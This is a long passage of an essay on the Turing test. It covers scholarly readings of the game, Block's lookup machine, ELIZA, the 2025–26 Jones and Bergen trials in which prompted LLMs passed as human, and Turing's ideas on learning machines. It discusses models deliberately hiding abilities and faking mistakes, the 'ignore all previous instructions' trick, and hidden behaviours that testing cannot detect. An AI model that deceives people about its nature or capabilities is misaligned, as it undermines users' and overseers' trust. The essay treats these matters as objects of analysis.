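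Still, Turing was probably not equally confident on both occasions. In 1950 he had also predicted that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. He may have become more careful after the paper appeared. According to IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, a BBC producer who met him in 1950 found him reluctant to talk about it and suspected that an unfavourable reception had made him "excessively cautious".

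### What did Turing intend?

Most people who describe the game today leave out the man and the woman. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, for example, describes a person, a machine and an interrogator who must decide which is which. Scholars disagree about whether this is the game Turing meant, how he would have scored it, and whether he wanted anyone to play it.

Copeland treats the imitation game as a practical test, like a driving test in which the examiner watches how the candidate drives and ignores what goes on in the candidate's head. The best passage for this view is near the end of the 1950 paper, where Turing wrote that the only really satisfactory support for his forecast would come from "waiting for the end of the century and then doing the experiment described". Earlier in the paper he had considered trying the experiment at once, with several interrogators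 and a count of the results. He explained that he didn't do so because he was asking about imaginable computers, not existing ones.

Sterrett (1999) argued in *Turing's Two Tests for Intelligence* that Turing's paper contains two tests that are not equivalent, although he presented them as if they were. In what she calls the Original Imitation Game Test, the man and the machine play separate rounds, and each tries to pass for a woman. Her best evidence is Turing's question whether the interrogator will "decide wrongly as often" when a machine replaces the man. In the Standard Turing Test, a machine competes directly with a person who only has to answer naturally.

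Sterrett prefers the original game because it makes the man think too. He has to notice when his habitual answer would give him away, suppress it and invent a better one. She compares this with *To Tell the Truth*, an American television game in which impostors claimed to be the same person as a real guest. When the guest was a professional sponge diver, a panellist asked one impostor to name his most dangerous enemy under water, and he said carelessness. Pressed to name a living creature, he mentioned sharks and barracuda but added that nothing was really dangerous. He did not know what a diver would say, but he guessed well enough what the panel would accept to convince three of its four members.

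Sterrett also argues that the interrogator's skill matters less in the original game, because a skilled interrogator is better at catching both the man and the machine. This is only partly true, since an interrogator who knows a lot about computers and little about people might catch every machine but hardly any of the men. Turing's later rule against expert jurors deals with this problem more directly.

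Outside the opening pages of Turing's paper, there is little evidence that he wanted the machine to impersonate a woman. Copeland argues against that reading in his introduction to a 2004 reprint of the paper. Later in the paper Turing gave the part of B to a man, and in 1952 he said that the machine has to "pretend to be a man". By "man" he probably meant a human being of either sex, as Colin Allen suggested and Sterrett finds very plausible. None of this refutes Sterrett, because she has always said that she was comparing the two tests, not claiming to know which one Turing had in mind.

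Copeland nevertheless keeps the game between the man and the woman, but only for scoring. Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges had called that game a red herring, and Copeland replies that it sets how often the machine has to win. On his reading, the machine pretends to be a human being, and it succeeds if interrogators are wrong about it as often as they are wrong about a man pretending to be a woman. Like Sterrett, he relies on the words "decide wrongly as often", which are the only scoring rule Turing gave in 1950, since the 70 per cent figure is a forecast.

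But Copeland's rule compares two different tasks. Telling a man from a woman by typed answers might be much harder or much easier than telling a person from a computer, and it is not obvious why one should set the standard for the other. Sterrett's version avoids this problem because the man and the machine both try to pass for a woman. Turing did not repeat the rule in 1952, when he asked only that the machine fool a considerable proportion of the jury.

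Gonçalves thinks these disputes about the details miss the point, because the game is a thought experiment. He compares Turing's changes to the game with a method that the physicist Ernst Mach described. In Mach's example, someone imagines dropping a stone from higher and higher. They have no reason to expect it to stop falling at any height, even at the distance of the moon, and so they come to see that the moon must be falling towards the Earth too. Turing similarly varied the players and the size of the computer so that his readers would find no point at which imitation had to fail.

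The passages that best support Gonçalves's reading are Turing's statement that he was asking about "imaginable computers" and his description of some of his own arguments as "recitations tending to produce belief". Turing's friend Robin Gandy, who remembered him reading parts of the paper aloud with a giggle, said that Turing meant the paper more as propaganda than as a contribution to philosophy. Gonçalves's reading also explains why the rules are so loose. Turing could easily have specified the number of rounds and the identity of player B if he had been planning a real trial.

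Reading the game as a thought experiment does not explain the sentence about waiting for the end of the century, which Gonçalves interprets as part of Turing's propaganda for research on machines that learn. Turing had also run a version of the chess experiment himself before 1948, and in 1952 he was still adding practical rules, such as one against expert jurors, that a thought experiment would hardly need. Most likely, Turing used the game in 1950 mainly to make an argument, and expected someone to actually play it once there were computers worth testing.

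## What does winning the imitation game show?

Turing's game requires a machine to sound human but not to feel anything. That would not have satisfied Geoffrey Jefferson. In *The mind of mechanical man*, Jefferson (1949) had demanded that a machine write a sonnet from felt emotion and know that it had written it. Crosthwaite (2011), in *Clockwork Automata, Artificial Intelligence, and Why the Body of the Author Matters*, quotes Jefferson's list of feelings he thought no mechanism could have, including pleasure at its successes, grief when its valves fuse and misery over its mistakes. A machine that merely signalled such feelings would not count, because Jefferson considered signalling "an easy contrivance".

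### Turing's oral examination

Turing answered with an imaginary oral examination. A machine has written a sonnet that opens with Shakespeare's line about a summer's day, and the examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well. The machine replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner points out that "a winter's day" would scan, and the machine answers that nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner then argues that Mr Pickwick, the cheerful hero of Dickens's novel, reminds people of Christmas, which is a winter's day. The machine says it doubts the examiner is serious, because people use "a winter's day" to mean a typical one.

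Turing didn't think Jefferson would call a machine "an easy contrivance" if it could answer questions well about a sonnet it had written. He took the phrase to cover devices such as a recording of someone reading a sonnet, with a switch to turn it on.

The examination answers half of Jefferson's demand well, the half about knowing what one has written. Some programs produce verse without this knowledge. Crosthwaite describes the inventor Ray Kurzweil's Cybernetic Poet, which analyses an author's poems and writes new ones in a similar style. After analysing poems by Keats and Wendy Dennis, it produced a haiku that begins "You broke my soul". An examiner who asked why it had chosen "soul" over "heart" would get no answer, because the program only writes poems. Turing's machine has to defend its choices when asked questions that nobody prepared it for.

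The machine's answer that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day does not show that it feels anything, because the answer could have come from books. Turing met Jefferson's demand for feeling with a different argument. If the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine, then the only way to be sure that a man thinks is to be that man. This leads to solipsism, the view that one can be certain only of one's own mind. People avoid the problem by "the polite convention that everyone thinks", and Turing expected Jefferson to extend the convention to machines rather than become a solipsist.

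Jefferson, a neurosurgeon, had a third option. He could say that other people have brains like his and that injuries to those brains change what people feel, so he has reasons beyond their words to believe they have feelings. A computer resembles people only in what it says. But this argument counts against any machine built differently from a brain, even one that did feel something, and Jefferson offered no other way to find out whether a machine feels.

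Turing admitted that there was some mystery about consciousness, but he didn't think anyone had to solve it before answering his question about the game. So he did change the subject from feeling, and he was open about it. A machine that passed his test would have shown that it could handle meanings, but whether it could feel grief would be as uncertain as before.

Another of Turing's examples shows that a win doesn't reveal how a machine arrived at its answers. A differential analyser calculates with continuously changing quantities instead of separate steps, so its answers are slightly inexact. A digital computer could pass for one. When asked for the value of π, it could choose at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.55, 0.19 and 0.06. The interrogator would find it very hard to tell the two machines apart, although they work on different principles.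 The example is an effective answer to the objection Turing was addressing, that a brain doesn't work in discrete steps.

### A machine that looks everything up

Turing saw part of this problem. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for the BBC discussion programme *The '51 Society*, Turing (1951) conceded that a sufficiently elaborate machine could do very well on any given range of tests, and that this would hardly prove his case. He thought such a machine would reveal its limits by repeating the same sort of mistake, unable to correct itself or to learn from anyone who argued with it. He would be much more impressed by a machine that learned from experience.

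An interrogator can apply this remedy during the game by pointing out a mistake, talking about something else for a while, and then setting a similar problem to see whether the machine has improved. A machine with a fixed set of prepared answers would usually fail this check, though the American philosopher Ned Block later described one that would pass.

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block imagined a very large team of programmers who list every possible typed conversation, up to an hour long, in which one side makes only sensible remarks. The list is finite because English has a finite number of words and people can type only so fast. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might decide to answer as Block's Aunt Bertha would. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. When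 the interrogator replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on.

If the programmers have done their job, the machine always answers sensibly. It would even pass Turing's test of correction, because the list includes conversations in which someone points out a mistake and Aunt Bertha learns from it. Yet Block judged that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every clever remark in advance. He concluded that intelligence depends partly on how a machine produces its behaviour, so no behaviour is sufficient for it, however good.

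Block compared the machine to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. This player appears to hold his own against both, but he is only passing their moves along.

Block denied that the same argument would rule out intelligence in every machine that people program. He held that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have an intelligence of its own, just as children do even if their parents brought them up with enormous skill. Another objection is that a machine using a list prepared last year can't discuss this morning's news. Block replied that an intelligent person stranded like Robinson Crusoe couldn't discuss it either.

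*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner process, shows its lack of intelligence. This is hard to accept if the interrogator sees only an hour of typing, since Block stipulates that every line will be sensible.

A better reason not to worry about meeting such a machine is its size. Suppose the interrogator could type any of 1,000 remarks at each turn, which is surely too few. The machine needs a reply to each, then a reply to each of 1,000 possible follow-ups, and so on. By the third turn it needs about a billion replies, too many for the 10⁹ binary digits of storage that Turing's forecast assumed. By the twentieth it needs about 10⁶⁰, billions of times the number of atoms in the Earth.

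Block's argument succeeds against anyone who defines intelligence as the ability to converse well, but it is much weaker against using conversation as evidence of intelligence. A machine that fits into a building and handles whatever people ask can't be relying on a complete list of possible conversations, so it must have some way of producing suitable answers to remarks that aren't stored in it. The conversation doesn't reveal how the machine does this, or how well the same method would work on other tasks.

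### Playing badly on purpose

Turing considered the objection that machines can't make mistakes, so an interrogator could expose one with a few sums. He replied that a machine programmed for the game would "deliberately introduce mistakes in a manner calculated to confuse the interrogator". He added that a mechanical fault would probably appear as a poor choice of which mistake to make.

The machine's task includes deception, which limits what the game can reveal about its abilities. A good sonnet shows that the machine can write one, but if it gets a sum wrong or declines to write about the Forth Bridge, the interrogator can't tell whether it could have succeeded. To pass as human, the machine must hide the abilities in which it surpasses people, and someone who wanted to know whether it might be dangerous would ask about those first.

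Asimov's modified Nestor also hid what it knew, until Susan Calvin set a test that exposed it. Turing's interrogator has fewer ways to expose a machine, because he can't demand practical demonstrations.

Answers about aims are even less useful. Everyone knows that the machine's aim during the game is to be taken for a person. If the interrogator asks what it wants from life, a machine that plays well will answer as a person would, whatever else it was built to do.

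### ELIZA and the prize contests

ELIZA, published by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum in 1966, was the first program to become famous for seeming human, and it used very simple tricks. In its best-known form it imitated a psychiatrist. It searched each sentence for key words, which Weizenbaum had ranked, and replied with a line he had written for the highest-ranking one. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", "father" outranked "everybody", and ELIZA asked what else came to mind when they thought of their father. It also swapped "you" and "me" to turn a remark into a question, and it stored sentences containing "my" to bring up later when it found no key word. According to Block, Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to the program privately.

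Gonçalves (2025) points out in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* that Weizenbaum called his experiment a striking form of Turing's test. But Weizenbaum's secretary was not an interrogator trying to expose a machine, and Block notes that ELIZA rarely fooled people for long if they set out to explore what it could do.

From the early 1990s the businessman Hugh Loebner sponsored an annual contest for programs of this type. A program called PC Therapist won the first three contests. In 1995 Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, urged Loebner to revoke his "stupid prize".

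In the same year Hayes and Ford, in *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, asked their colleagues to drop the test as a goal. They argued that the test is a badly designed experiment, because success means the judge failed to find a difference, and a cleverer judge might have found one. They also thought it rewarded the wrong skills, and wrote that a machine built to win would be "an artificial con artist". One winning program in the Loebner contest sometimes mistyped a word and then backspaced to correct it at human speed. Some judges in the contest had taken a woman for a machine because she wrote long, informative, well-composed paragraphs.

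Hayes and Ford's best-known comparison is with flight. For centuries inventors tried to copy birds, with flapping wings and even beaks. They made rapid progress only after they gave this up and worked on lift and stability as separate problems, and the aeroplanes that resulted could not pass for birds. Hayes and Ford thought that the most useful programs would also be unlike people, and that it was silly to spend time hiding a program's inhuman talents.

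Hayes and Ford were less convincing when they claimed that the game can test only for complete success. Playing many rounds gives a percentage, which can rise or fall. *Why The Turing Test is AI's Biggest Blind Alley* also objects that the result is all or nothing. It blames commentators for renaming the game a test and claims that Turing was always careful to call it a game, although he referred to "our test" in the 1950 paper, in his reply to Jefferson.

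### The trials by Jones and Bergen

For decades no machine came close to winning against an attentive interrogator. In earlier three-party trials with language models, including one by Temtsin and colleagues, interrogators identified the machine more than 90 per cent of the time. That changed with the experiments in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026). The first results circulated in 2025, and a leading American journal published the experiments in May 2026. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego, and then 158 people through Prolific, a service that pays members of the public to take part in research.

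Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human player. The interrogator could chat with a person and a machine for up to five minutes, using two windows on a split screen. The machine's messages arrived after a delay that depended on their length. The interrogator then chose which of the two was human, said how confident they were, and gave a reason. The trials produced 1,023 usable games, and a typical one had eight messages and lasted a little over four minutes.

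The machines were three large language models and a version of ELIZA, which was included to check that the interrogators were paying attention. All the language models received written instructions, called a prompt. The basic prompt told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human. It also supplied recent news and details that the human players would know. A longer "persona" prompt added instructions to imitate a rather introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen picked this persona after trying five prompts and seven models in a preliminary study.

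These are the percentages of games in which the interrogator chose the machine as the human:

| Machine | Students | Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

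If interrogators couldn't tell the players apart, each machine would win about half its games. With the persona, LLaMa came close to that, and interrogators picked GPT-4.5 over the real person as the human nearly three times out of four. ELIZA's low scores show that the interrogators weren't simply guessing.

With the persona, both models easily exceeded the 30 per cent in Turing's forecast, and with the basic prompt they also exceeded it when the two groups were combined. But 30 per cent is a low threshold. Among the Prolific participants, ELIZA, a program that matches key words, won 20 games out of 73, or 27 per cent, which is within three points of the level that Turing expected to take fifty years. According to Jones and Bergen, many who chose ELIZA as the human did so because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI.

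Turing's other standard, matching a man who pretends to be a woman, is harder to apply because Jones and Bergen did not run that game. In Temtsin and colleagues' study, the men succeeded in 57 per cent of their rounds. GPT-4.5's 73 per cent is well above this and LLaMa's 56 per cent is about the same, but the comparison is loose because the two studies used different interrogators, who were judging different things. Both models met the standard that most people now use, which is that interrogators do no better than chance.

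Because five minutes is short, Jones and Bergen ran another trial with fifteen-minute games. It had 205 Prolific participants and 396 games, with a median of 22 messages per conversation. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used its successor, GPT-5. With the persona prompt, GPT-5 won 59 per cent of its games and LLaMa won 56 per cent, while ELIZA's win rate fell to 17 per cent.

Jones and Bergen rightly conclude that extra time did not make interrogators reliable at identifying the machine, although it may have helped a little. LLaMa had won 65 per cent of its five-minute games against the same kind of participant. The nine-point drop in the longer games could be luck, but in the shorter trials, too, interrogators did better against LLaMa when the game went on longer. They leave games of an hour or more to future work, along with expert judges, prizes for correct answers, and interrogators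 who have practised. People who said they knew a lot about language models did no better than others in these trials. That is some reason to doubt that experts would win easily, although knowing about language models isn't the same as being trained to detect them.

### What the interrogators were judging

Turing's sample questions were about poetry, arithmetic and chess. Few of the interrogators asked anything similar. They made small talk in 61 per cent of games and asked about opinions, feelings or experiences in half, but tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. When they explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned the style of the writing or the flow of the conversation. Not knowing something was one of the better signs that a player was human.

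The most accurate interrogators typed something odd, such as random letters, or told the player to ignore all previous instructions, a common trick for making a language model abandon its prompt. Few people tried this, and those who did may just have been better at the game. Questions about human experiences were among the least effective, perhaps because language models learn from enormous amounts of text in which people describe being in love or feeling the wind on their faces.

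Jones and Bergen therefore suggest that the game tests humanlikeness rather than intelligence. More exactly, it measures how well a player fits the interrogator's idea of a human being. This explains how a machine can beat real people at seeming human. GPT-4.5 was instructed to act like a particular young person, while the human players were simply themselves.

It also means that GPT-4.5 was distinguishable from a person. Interrogators misread the difference, and would have been right 73 per cent of the time if they had reversed every verdict. Jones and Bergen reply that two human players wouldn't always split the votes evenly either, since some people come across as more human than others. That is true of individuals, but GPT-4.5 was judged human more often than the human players as a group.

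The persona prompt raises Block's question about whose cleverness the test shows, because GPT-4.5's score fell by half without it. Bergen, in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, says the models can appear human but may be less able to work out what appearing human requires. The people who wrote the prompt chose the strategy, but they didn't write the replies, and no one could have written them in advance for a thousand different conversations. The models therefore deserve much more of the credit than Block's machine would, though the interrogators' small talk gave them little chance to show how much.

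### The dispute at the test's seventy-fifth anniversary

In 2025 the Turing test was criticised again at a Royal Society event in London marking the anniversary of Turing's paper. That October, Gonçalves defended the test at a Cambridge conference called The Next Turing Tests. His article based on the talk answers six complaints. Critics say that the test encourages deception, that Turing didn't realise how easily people are fooled, and that the test is a poor measure of AI. They also say that Turing's paper is unserious or contradictory, that imitating people is a harmful goal, and that passing the test teaches nothing.

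Gonçalves blames most of this on Weizenbaum. Turing had asked whether a machine could learn enough to converse competently, and he expected the project to take fifty years. Weizenbaum published an article in 1962 on how to make a computer *appear* intelligent. He wanted to know how little a program needed to fool people, and he found an answer within four years.

Gonçalves is right that Turing knew how easily people see minds in machines. In 1948 Turing remarked that playing chess against a program feels like a contest with something alive. He still chose ordinary people as judges, and Gonçalves suggests this was because Turing expected experts, who can explain how a machine works, to make the opposite mistake.

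Gonçalves goes further and claims that Turing's test excludes any machine engineered specifically to pass it. He relies on Turing's remark that human fallibility should arise naturally when a machine learns, without special coaching, and on Turing's 1951 objection to rigging a machine's education. But Turing's sentence about deliberate arithmetic mistakes refers to a machine "programmed for playing the game", and in 1952 he allowed the machine all sorts of tricks. Turing hoped for a machine that learned but didn't require one. Under Gonçalves's rule, a model that needs a persona prompt might not qualify, and he doesn't discuss this when he accepts that language models now pass.

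The complaint about imitation is partly economic. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson has argued that workers lose bargaining power when machines replace them instead of helping them. Gonçalves replies that employers were replacing craftsmen with machines long before Turing, and that critics should look at who collects the profits, a point Norbert Wiener would have agreed with.

On the last complaint, Gonçalves argues that passing the test has taught people that learning machines improve markedly once they pass certain thresholds of data and computing power, and that a machine can master language from patterns of use without handwritten rules. Both discoveries are important, but researchers made them by building and measuring language models, and would have made them even if nobody had ever played the game. Gonçalves also asks who would previously have said that using language requires no intelligence.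 Block came close in 1981, when he argued that a machine could in principle converse perfectly without intelligence.

The defence works best for the 1950 paper, which aimed to persuade people that a digital computer might one day converse like a person. Machines can now do this for at least fifteen minutes, so that argument is settled. The defence works less well for the game as a way of measuring machines, since Jones and Bergen's interrogators did not learn how the models worked or how good they were at mathematics.

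### The machine's aims

The trials also didn't show what the models would do outside the game. Suppose that one company builds a machine to help its customers, another builds one to collect its customers' passwords, and the two machines play equally well. In the game, both would try to pass as a person by chatting about work and the weather, and nobody could tell from their win rates which was which. The trials came close to demonstrating this, since the same model, GPT-4.5, won 36 per cent of its games under one prompt and 73 per cent under another.

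A high score does show that a machine can deceive people about what it is, which matters for safety. Jones, in UC San Diego's account, calls the test "a game about lying for the models" and says that they seem to be very good at it. But the models lied because the experimenters had told them to. The result doesn't show whether a model would deceive anyone without such an instruction, or refuse to if a criminal gave it one. Bergen mentions people who would like to use bots to talk others into revealing their social security numbers. The aim would then be that of the person who wrote the prompt, and the victim couldn't infer it from the conversation any more than Turing's interrogator could.

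## Can a machine do more than it is told, and how would it get its aims?

GPT-4.5 lied about being human because the experimenters had told it to. This fits Samuel's view that a machine puts out only what someone has put in. Ada Lovelace took a similar view in 1843, writing that Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". In May 1951 three speakers in a BBC radio series on computers disagreed about her remark. Turing, one of the three, thought that people could teach a machine, as they teach a child, to do things they didn't know how to order it to do. The teacher would have to give the machine something to aim at, and Turing tried several ways of doing this between 1948 and 1951.

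### Hartree, Newman and Turing on Lovelace

No recordings of the series survive, but *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (Jones, 2004) describes the talks from the BBC's transcripts. Douglas Hartree, a mathematical physicist at Cambridge, spoke first, on 5 May. He explained that a program can change its own instructions during a calculation, but warned listeners not to conclude that the machine is thinking for itself. The programmer has to work out every such change beforehand, and the machine carries it out "literally and blindly and without thinking". Even a computer that played chess would only carry out operations somebody had programmed, so Hartree thought Lovelace's words still applied.

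Max Newman was less sure when he spoke on 8 May. He said that a computer obeys instructions only as a train obeys the points, going to Crewe if they are set one way and to Macclesfield if they are set the other. But he added that even a fairly short program can produce such a complicated network of operations that its author can't predict what the machine will do. Lovelace's remark therefore "needs to be received with some reserve". Jones considers the railway comparison misleading, because people know in advance where a train will go. Newman's two claims are compatible, though, because people may be unable to foresee the result of a million steps even when each step follows strictly from the one before.

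In his 15 May talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, Turing agreed that Lovelace had described how people actually used computers. A mathematician plans the whole calculation, and the less doubt there is about what will happen, the more pleased he is. But Turing thought people could use computers differently.

Turing also noted that Lovelace wrote that the engine can do whatever people know how to order, whereas Hartree had quoted her as saying that it can *only* do this. Turing admitted that the rest of her passage suggests the stronger claim, which he rejected. He agreed that a machine can do only what people order it to do, unless it is faulty, but argued that they may not know what their orders will lead to.

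A puzzle from Turing's 1950 paper makes a good example, though he used it for another purpose. The task is to find a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. A programmer can order a computer to try 51, 52, 53 and so on without knowing the answer. The computer stops at 81, because 8 + 1 = 9 and 9² = 81. The programmer didn't know that ordering the search amounted to ordering the machine to print 81.

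Maurice Wilkes, who ran the Cambridge computer and gave the last talk in the series, said that programmers often made trivial slips, such as forgetting to clear a register before adding up a list of numbers. Careful reading didn't catch them all, and finding the rest took much of the time needed to get a new problem running. So even in routine calculations, people often gave orders without knowing what those orders meant.

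Hartree and Turing agreed more than their talks suggest. Hartree wrote in 1949 that Lovelace's remark doesn't rule out electronic equipment that could acquire conditioned reflexes and learn from them, and Turing quoted the passage with approval. Turing added that Babbage's Analytical Engine was a universal machine, so if any digital computer could learn, the Engine could have learned too, given the right program and enough storage and speed. He doubted that this argument had occurred to Babbage or Lovelace.

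### What counts as originating something?

Another version of Lovelace's objection was that a machine can never take anyone by surprise. Turing replied in 1950 that machines often surprised him, because he guessed at things like voltages instead of working them out. This is a poor example, since a wrong guess about a voltage shows only that the engineer was careless. But Turing also identified the mistake behind the objection, which is to assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees everything that follows from it. Mathematicians, for example, can know the axioms and still have theorems left to prove.

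Turing set a better standard in his 1951 talk. If a program led a machine to do "something interesting which we had not anticipated", he would say that the machine had originated it. The word "interesting" matters because a roulette wheel originates nothing, even though nobody can anticipate its results. Turing didn't explain what makes a result interesting, so people would have to decide case by case.

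In his 1948 report for the National Physical Laboratory, Turing had already considered some critics' view that any intelligence in a machine only reflects its maker's. He compared this to giving a teacher the credit for his pupil's discoveries. The teacher may be pleased with his methods and may have foreseen roughly what the pupil would do, but he can't claim results he didn't communicate to the pupil.

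In his 1950 paper, Turing wanted more from a machine than an occasional surprise. An idea that someone puts into a machine usually has an effect that soon dies away, like the sound of a piano string after the hammer strikes it. He compared this to a neutron entering an atomic pile too small to sustain a chain reaction. In a larger pile, the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile. He thought most human minds were "subcritical", meaning one idea produces fewer than one new idea on average, while a few people could develop a whole theory from a single suggestion.

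If each idea leads to half an idea on average, one suggestion produces two ideas in total, counting itself (1 + ½ + ¼ + ...). If each leads to nine-tenths of an idea, the total is ten. At or above the threshold of one, the expected total has no limit. Turing asked whether a machine could be supercritical, and admitted that the comparison didn't prove it could.

He also compared giving a machine orders to planting a seed, which comes up whether or not the gardener understands germination. The comparison is more reassuring than it should be, because the gardener still knows what will come up, since people have grown beans before, and nobody has that kind of experience with an entirely new program.

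### The program that replied with numbers

Turing had a program on the Manchester computer that used only 1,000 units of storage. Given a sixteen-figure number, it returned another number within two seconds. He defied anyone to predict from its results what it would return for a number they hadn't tried.

He was arguing against people who thought no complete laws govern human behaviour. If observers can't discover the laws of a small program by watching it, their failure to discover the laws of a person's behaviour doesn't show that there are none.

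There are about 10¹⁶ numbers to try, which would take more than 600 million years at two seconds each. In a thousand years, the period Turing suggested, an observer could try about 16 billion, fewer than two in every million. But the main difficulty is the number of programs to check, rather than a shortage of replies. If a unit of storage holds one binary digit, there are at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible programs. Each reply can supply about 53 binary digits of information, so in principle about nineteen replies might be enough to identify the program. The observer would still have to check those replies against far more possible programs than there are atoms in the universe.

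This doesn't refute Lovelace, because Turing knew the program's rules and could have worked out any reply with pencil and paper. It matters more to anyone who has to judge a machine from outside. If Turing had added a special reply to one particular number, someone who tested the machine for a thousand years would almost certainly never discover it, and would have no reason to suspect it.

Most machines aren't built to be unpredictable, and people often predict one another fairly well. The program shows that a long record of past behaviour can fail as a guide to new situations, but not how often it will.

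### Training with pleasure and pain

Turing's universal machine of 1936 needed a complete table of instructions for each task. Gonçalves points out that by 1950 Turing also expected machines to take on new tasks by changing their own structure as they learned. Turing described the experiments behind this change in his 1948 report, which discussed *unorganised machines*, whose parts are connected largely at random. He suggested that a baby's brain begins as something like this. People train children partly by reward and punishment, so he tried to organise a machine with two inputs, one for pleasure and one for pain.

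The machine had a table that was meant to list what it should do in every situation, but most of the entries were blank. It followed three rules:

- On reaching a blank, the machine chooses an action at random and enters it in the table tentatively.
- A pain signal cancels all the tentative entries.
- A pleasure signal makes all the tentative entries permanent.

Unlike Ashby's homeostat, this machine keeps what has worked. But the signals are crude, because each one applies to every tentative entry at once. If the machine makes three random choices and the teacher rewards the result of the third, all three become permanent, even if the first two were useless or harmful. A pain signal can erase good choices in the same way.

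The timing of the signals therefore matters a great deal. Suppose a task needs ten correct choices in a row, each between two actions. If the teacher judges only the final result, the machine will need 1,024 attempts on average to get everything right by chance. If the teacher responds to each choice as the machine makes it, the machine will need an average of two attempts per choice, or twenty in total. But the teacher can respond this way only if he can see the separate steps and knows which ones are right.

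Turing carried out the training on paper, since he had no suitable computer, and succeeded in turning one such machine into a universal machine. He called his method "perhaps a little disappointing". He first applied pain continuously, so that nothing became fixed, and watched the machine for some thousands of moves. He worked out from its visible actions which internal situation it was in at any moment, and then planned how to organise it. As he acknowledged, studying the machine's internal workings before training it isn't much like teaching a child.

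Turing also thought this result was only half of what intelligence requires. A universal machine carries out any instructions it receives, which he called the most extreme form of discipline. An intelligent machine would need initiative as well, which he didn't claim to have produced. He wanted to try methods closer to ordinary education but found the work too laborious to do by hand.

### The child machine

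By 1950 Turing had a practical reason to prefer teaching a machine to writing its whole program by hand. He thought a program that could play the imitation game might need about 10⁹ binary digits, and he could write about a thousand a day. He estimated that at that rate sixty people would need fifty years, provided none of their work was discarded. The estimate also assumes that they worked every day of the year, since 60 × 1,000 × 365 × 50 is just over a billion.

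Turing therefore proposed a *child machine*, a relatively simple program that would become intelligent through teaching. An adult mind results from its state at birth, its education and its other experience. He hoped that the state at birth was simple enough to program. He imagined the child's brain as a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and assumed that teaching the machine would take about as much work as educating a human child.

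Turing did not expect anyone to design a good child machine at the first attempt. An experimenter would teach one, see how well it learned, change the design and try again. Turing compared this to evolution, with the machine's structure as the hereditary material and the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He expected it to be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a change that will correct it. Butler had described buyers selecting machines for their usefulness. Turing's experimenter would select them for how well they learn, but neither kind of selection tests what a machine will pursue once it has learned.

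The lessons would have to differ from a child's. A machine without legs can't go out to fill the coal scuttle, and Turing joked that other children would make too much fun of it at school. He cited Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, to show that education is possible without ordinary senses, as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions.

Turing defined reward and punishment signals by their effects. Whatever happened shortly before a punishment signal becomes unlikely to happen again, and whatever led up to a reward signal becomes more likely. He noted that this definition doesn't presuppose any feelings in the machine, so it avoids the question of pain raised by Dr Gall's robots. The teacher also never states an aim. He only makes some actions more frequent and others less so, and anyone who wants to know the machine's aim has to infer it from the resulting behaviour.

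Turing said he had taught one such machine a few things, but by a method "too unorthodox" for the experiment to count as a real success. He was probably referring to his 1948 work.

### How much can rewards teach?

Rewards and punishments are also a very slow way to communicate. Turing pointed out that if a teacher has no other channel, the pupil receives at most one yes-or-no answer's worth of information per signal. So *n* signals can distinguish between at most 2ⁿ behaviours, which is 1,024 for ten signals and about a million for twenty.

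Turing showed how little this is by imagining a child who has to learn the poem "Casabianca" by a guessing game in which every "no" is a blow. The first line, "The boy stood on the burning deck", has 33 characters, counting spaces. With 26 letters and a space, there are 27³³ possible strings of that length, so the child needs at least 157 yes-or-no answers to be sure of finding the right one. If half of them are "no", the child takes nearly eighty blows to learn the first line. A child who knew English would need fewer, because many strings of letters make no sense, but would still take many blows to learn the whole poem.

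The limit also affects how precisely a teacher can determine what a machine will do. If a machine must learn to answer yes or no to twenty questions, there are 1,048,576 possible sets of answers. After the teacher has corrected its answers to ten questions, 1,024 of those sets still agree with what he has taught. The machine's answers to the other ten depend on how its design extends the lessons to new cases, so two machines could receive the same rewards and then behave differently.

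Turing therefore wanted "unemotional" channels through which the teacher could send orders in some language, perhaps a symbolic one. The teacher would first use rewards and punishments to train the machine to obey these orders. After that, the teacher could send the whole first line of "Casabianca" in one message, and would need far fewer rewards and punishments.

This makes obedience a trained habit. Turing observed that learned processes never produce a result with complete certainty, because if they did, nobody could unlearn them. He used this to explain why a taught machine would make human-looking mistakes, but it also means that a machine that has learned to obey will sometimes fail to obey.

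### How an order becomes an action

Turing also suggested a more elaborate child machine with a complete system of logic built in. Most of its store would hold statements, each with a status such as well-established fact, conjecture, proved theorem or statement from an authority. Some statements would be *imperatives*, or orders. The machine would be built to carry out an imperative automatically as soon as it classed it as "well established".

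His example is a teacher who tells the machine to do its homework:

1. The machine records as a well-established fact that the teacher says "Do your homework now".
2. It already holds as well established that everything the teacher says is true.
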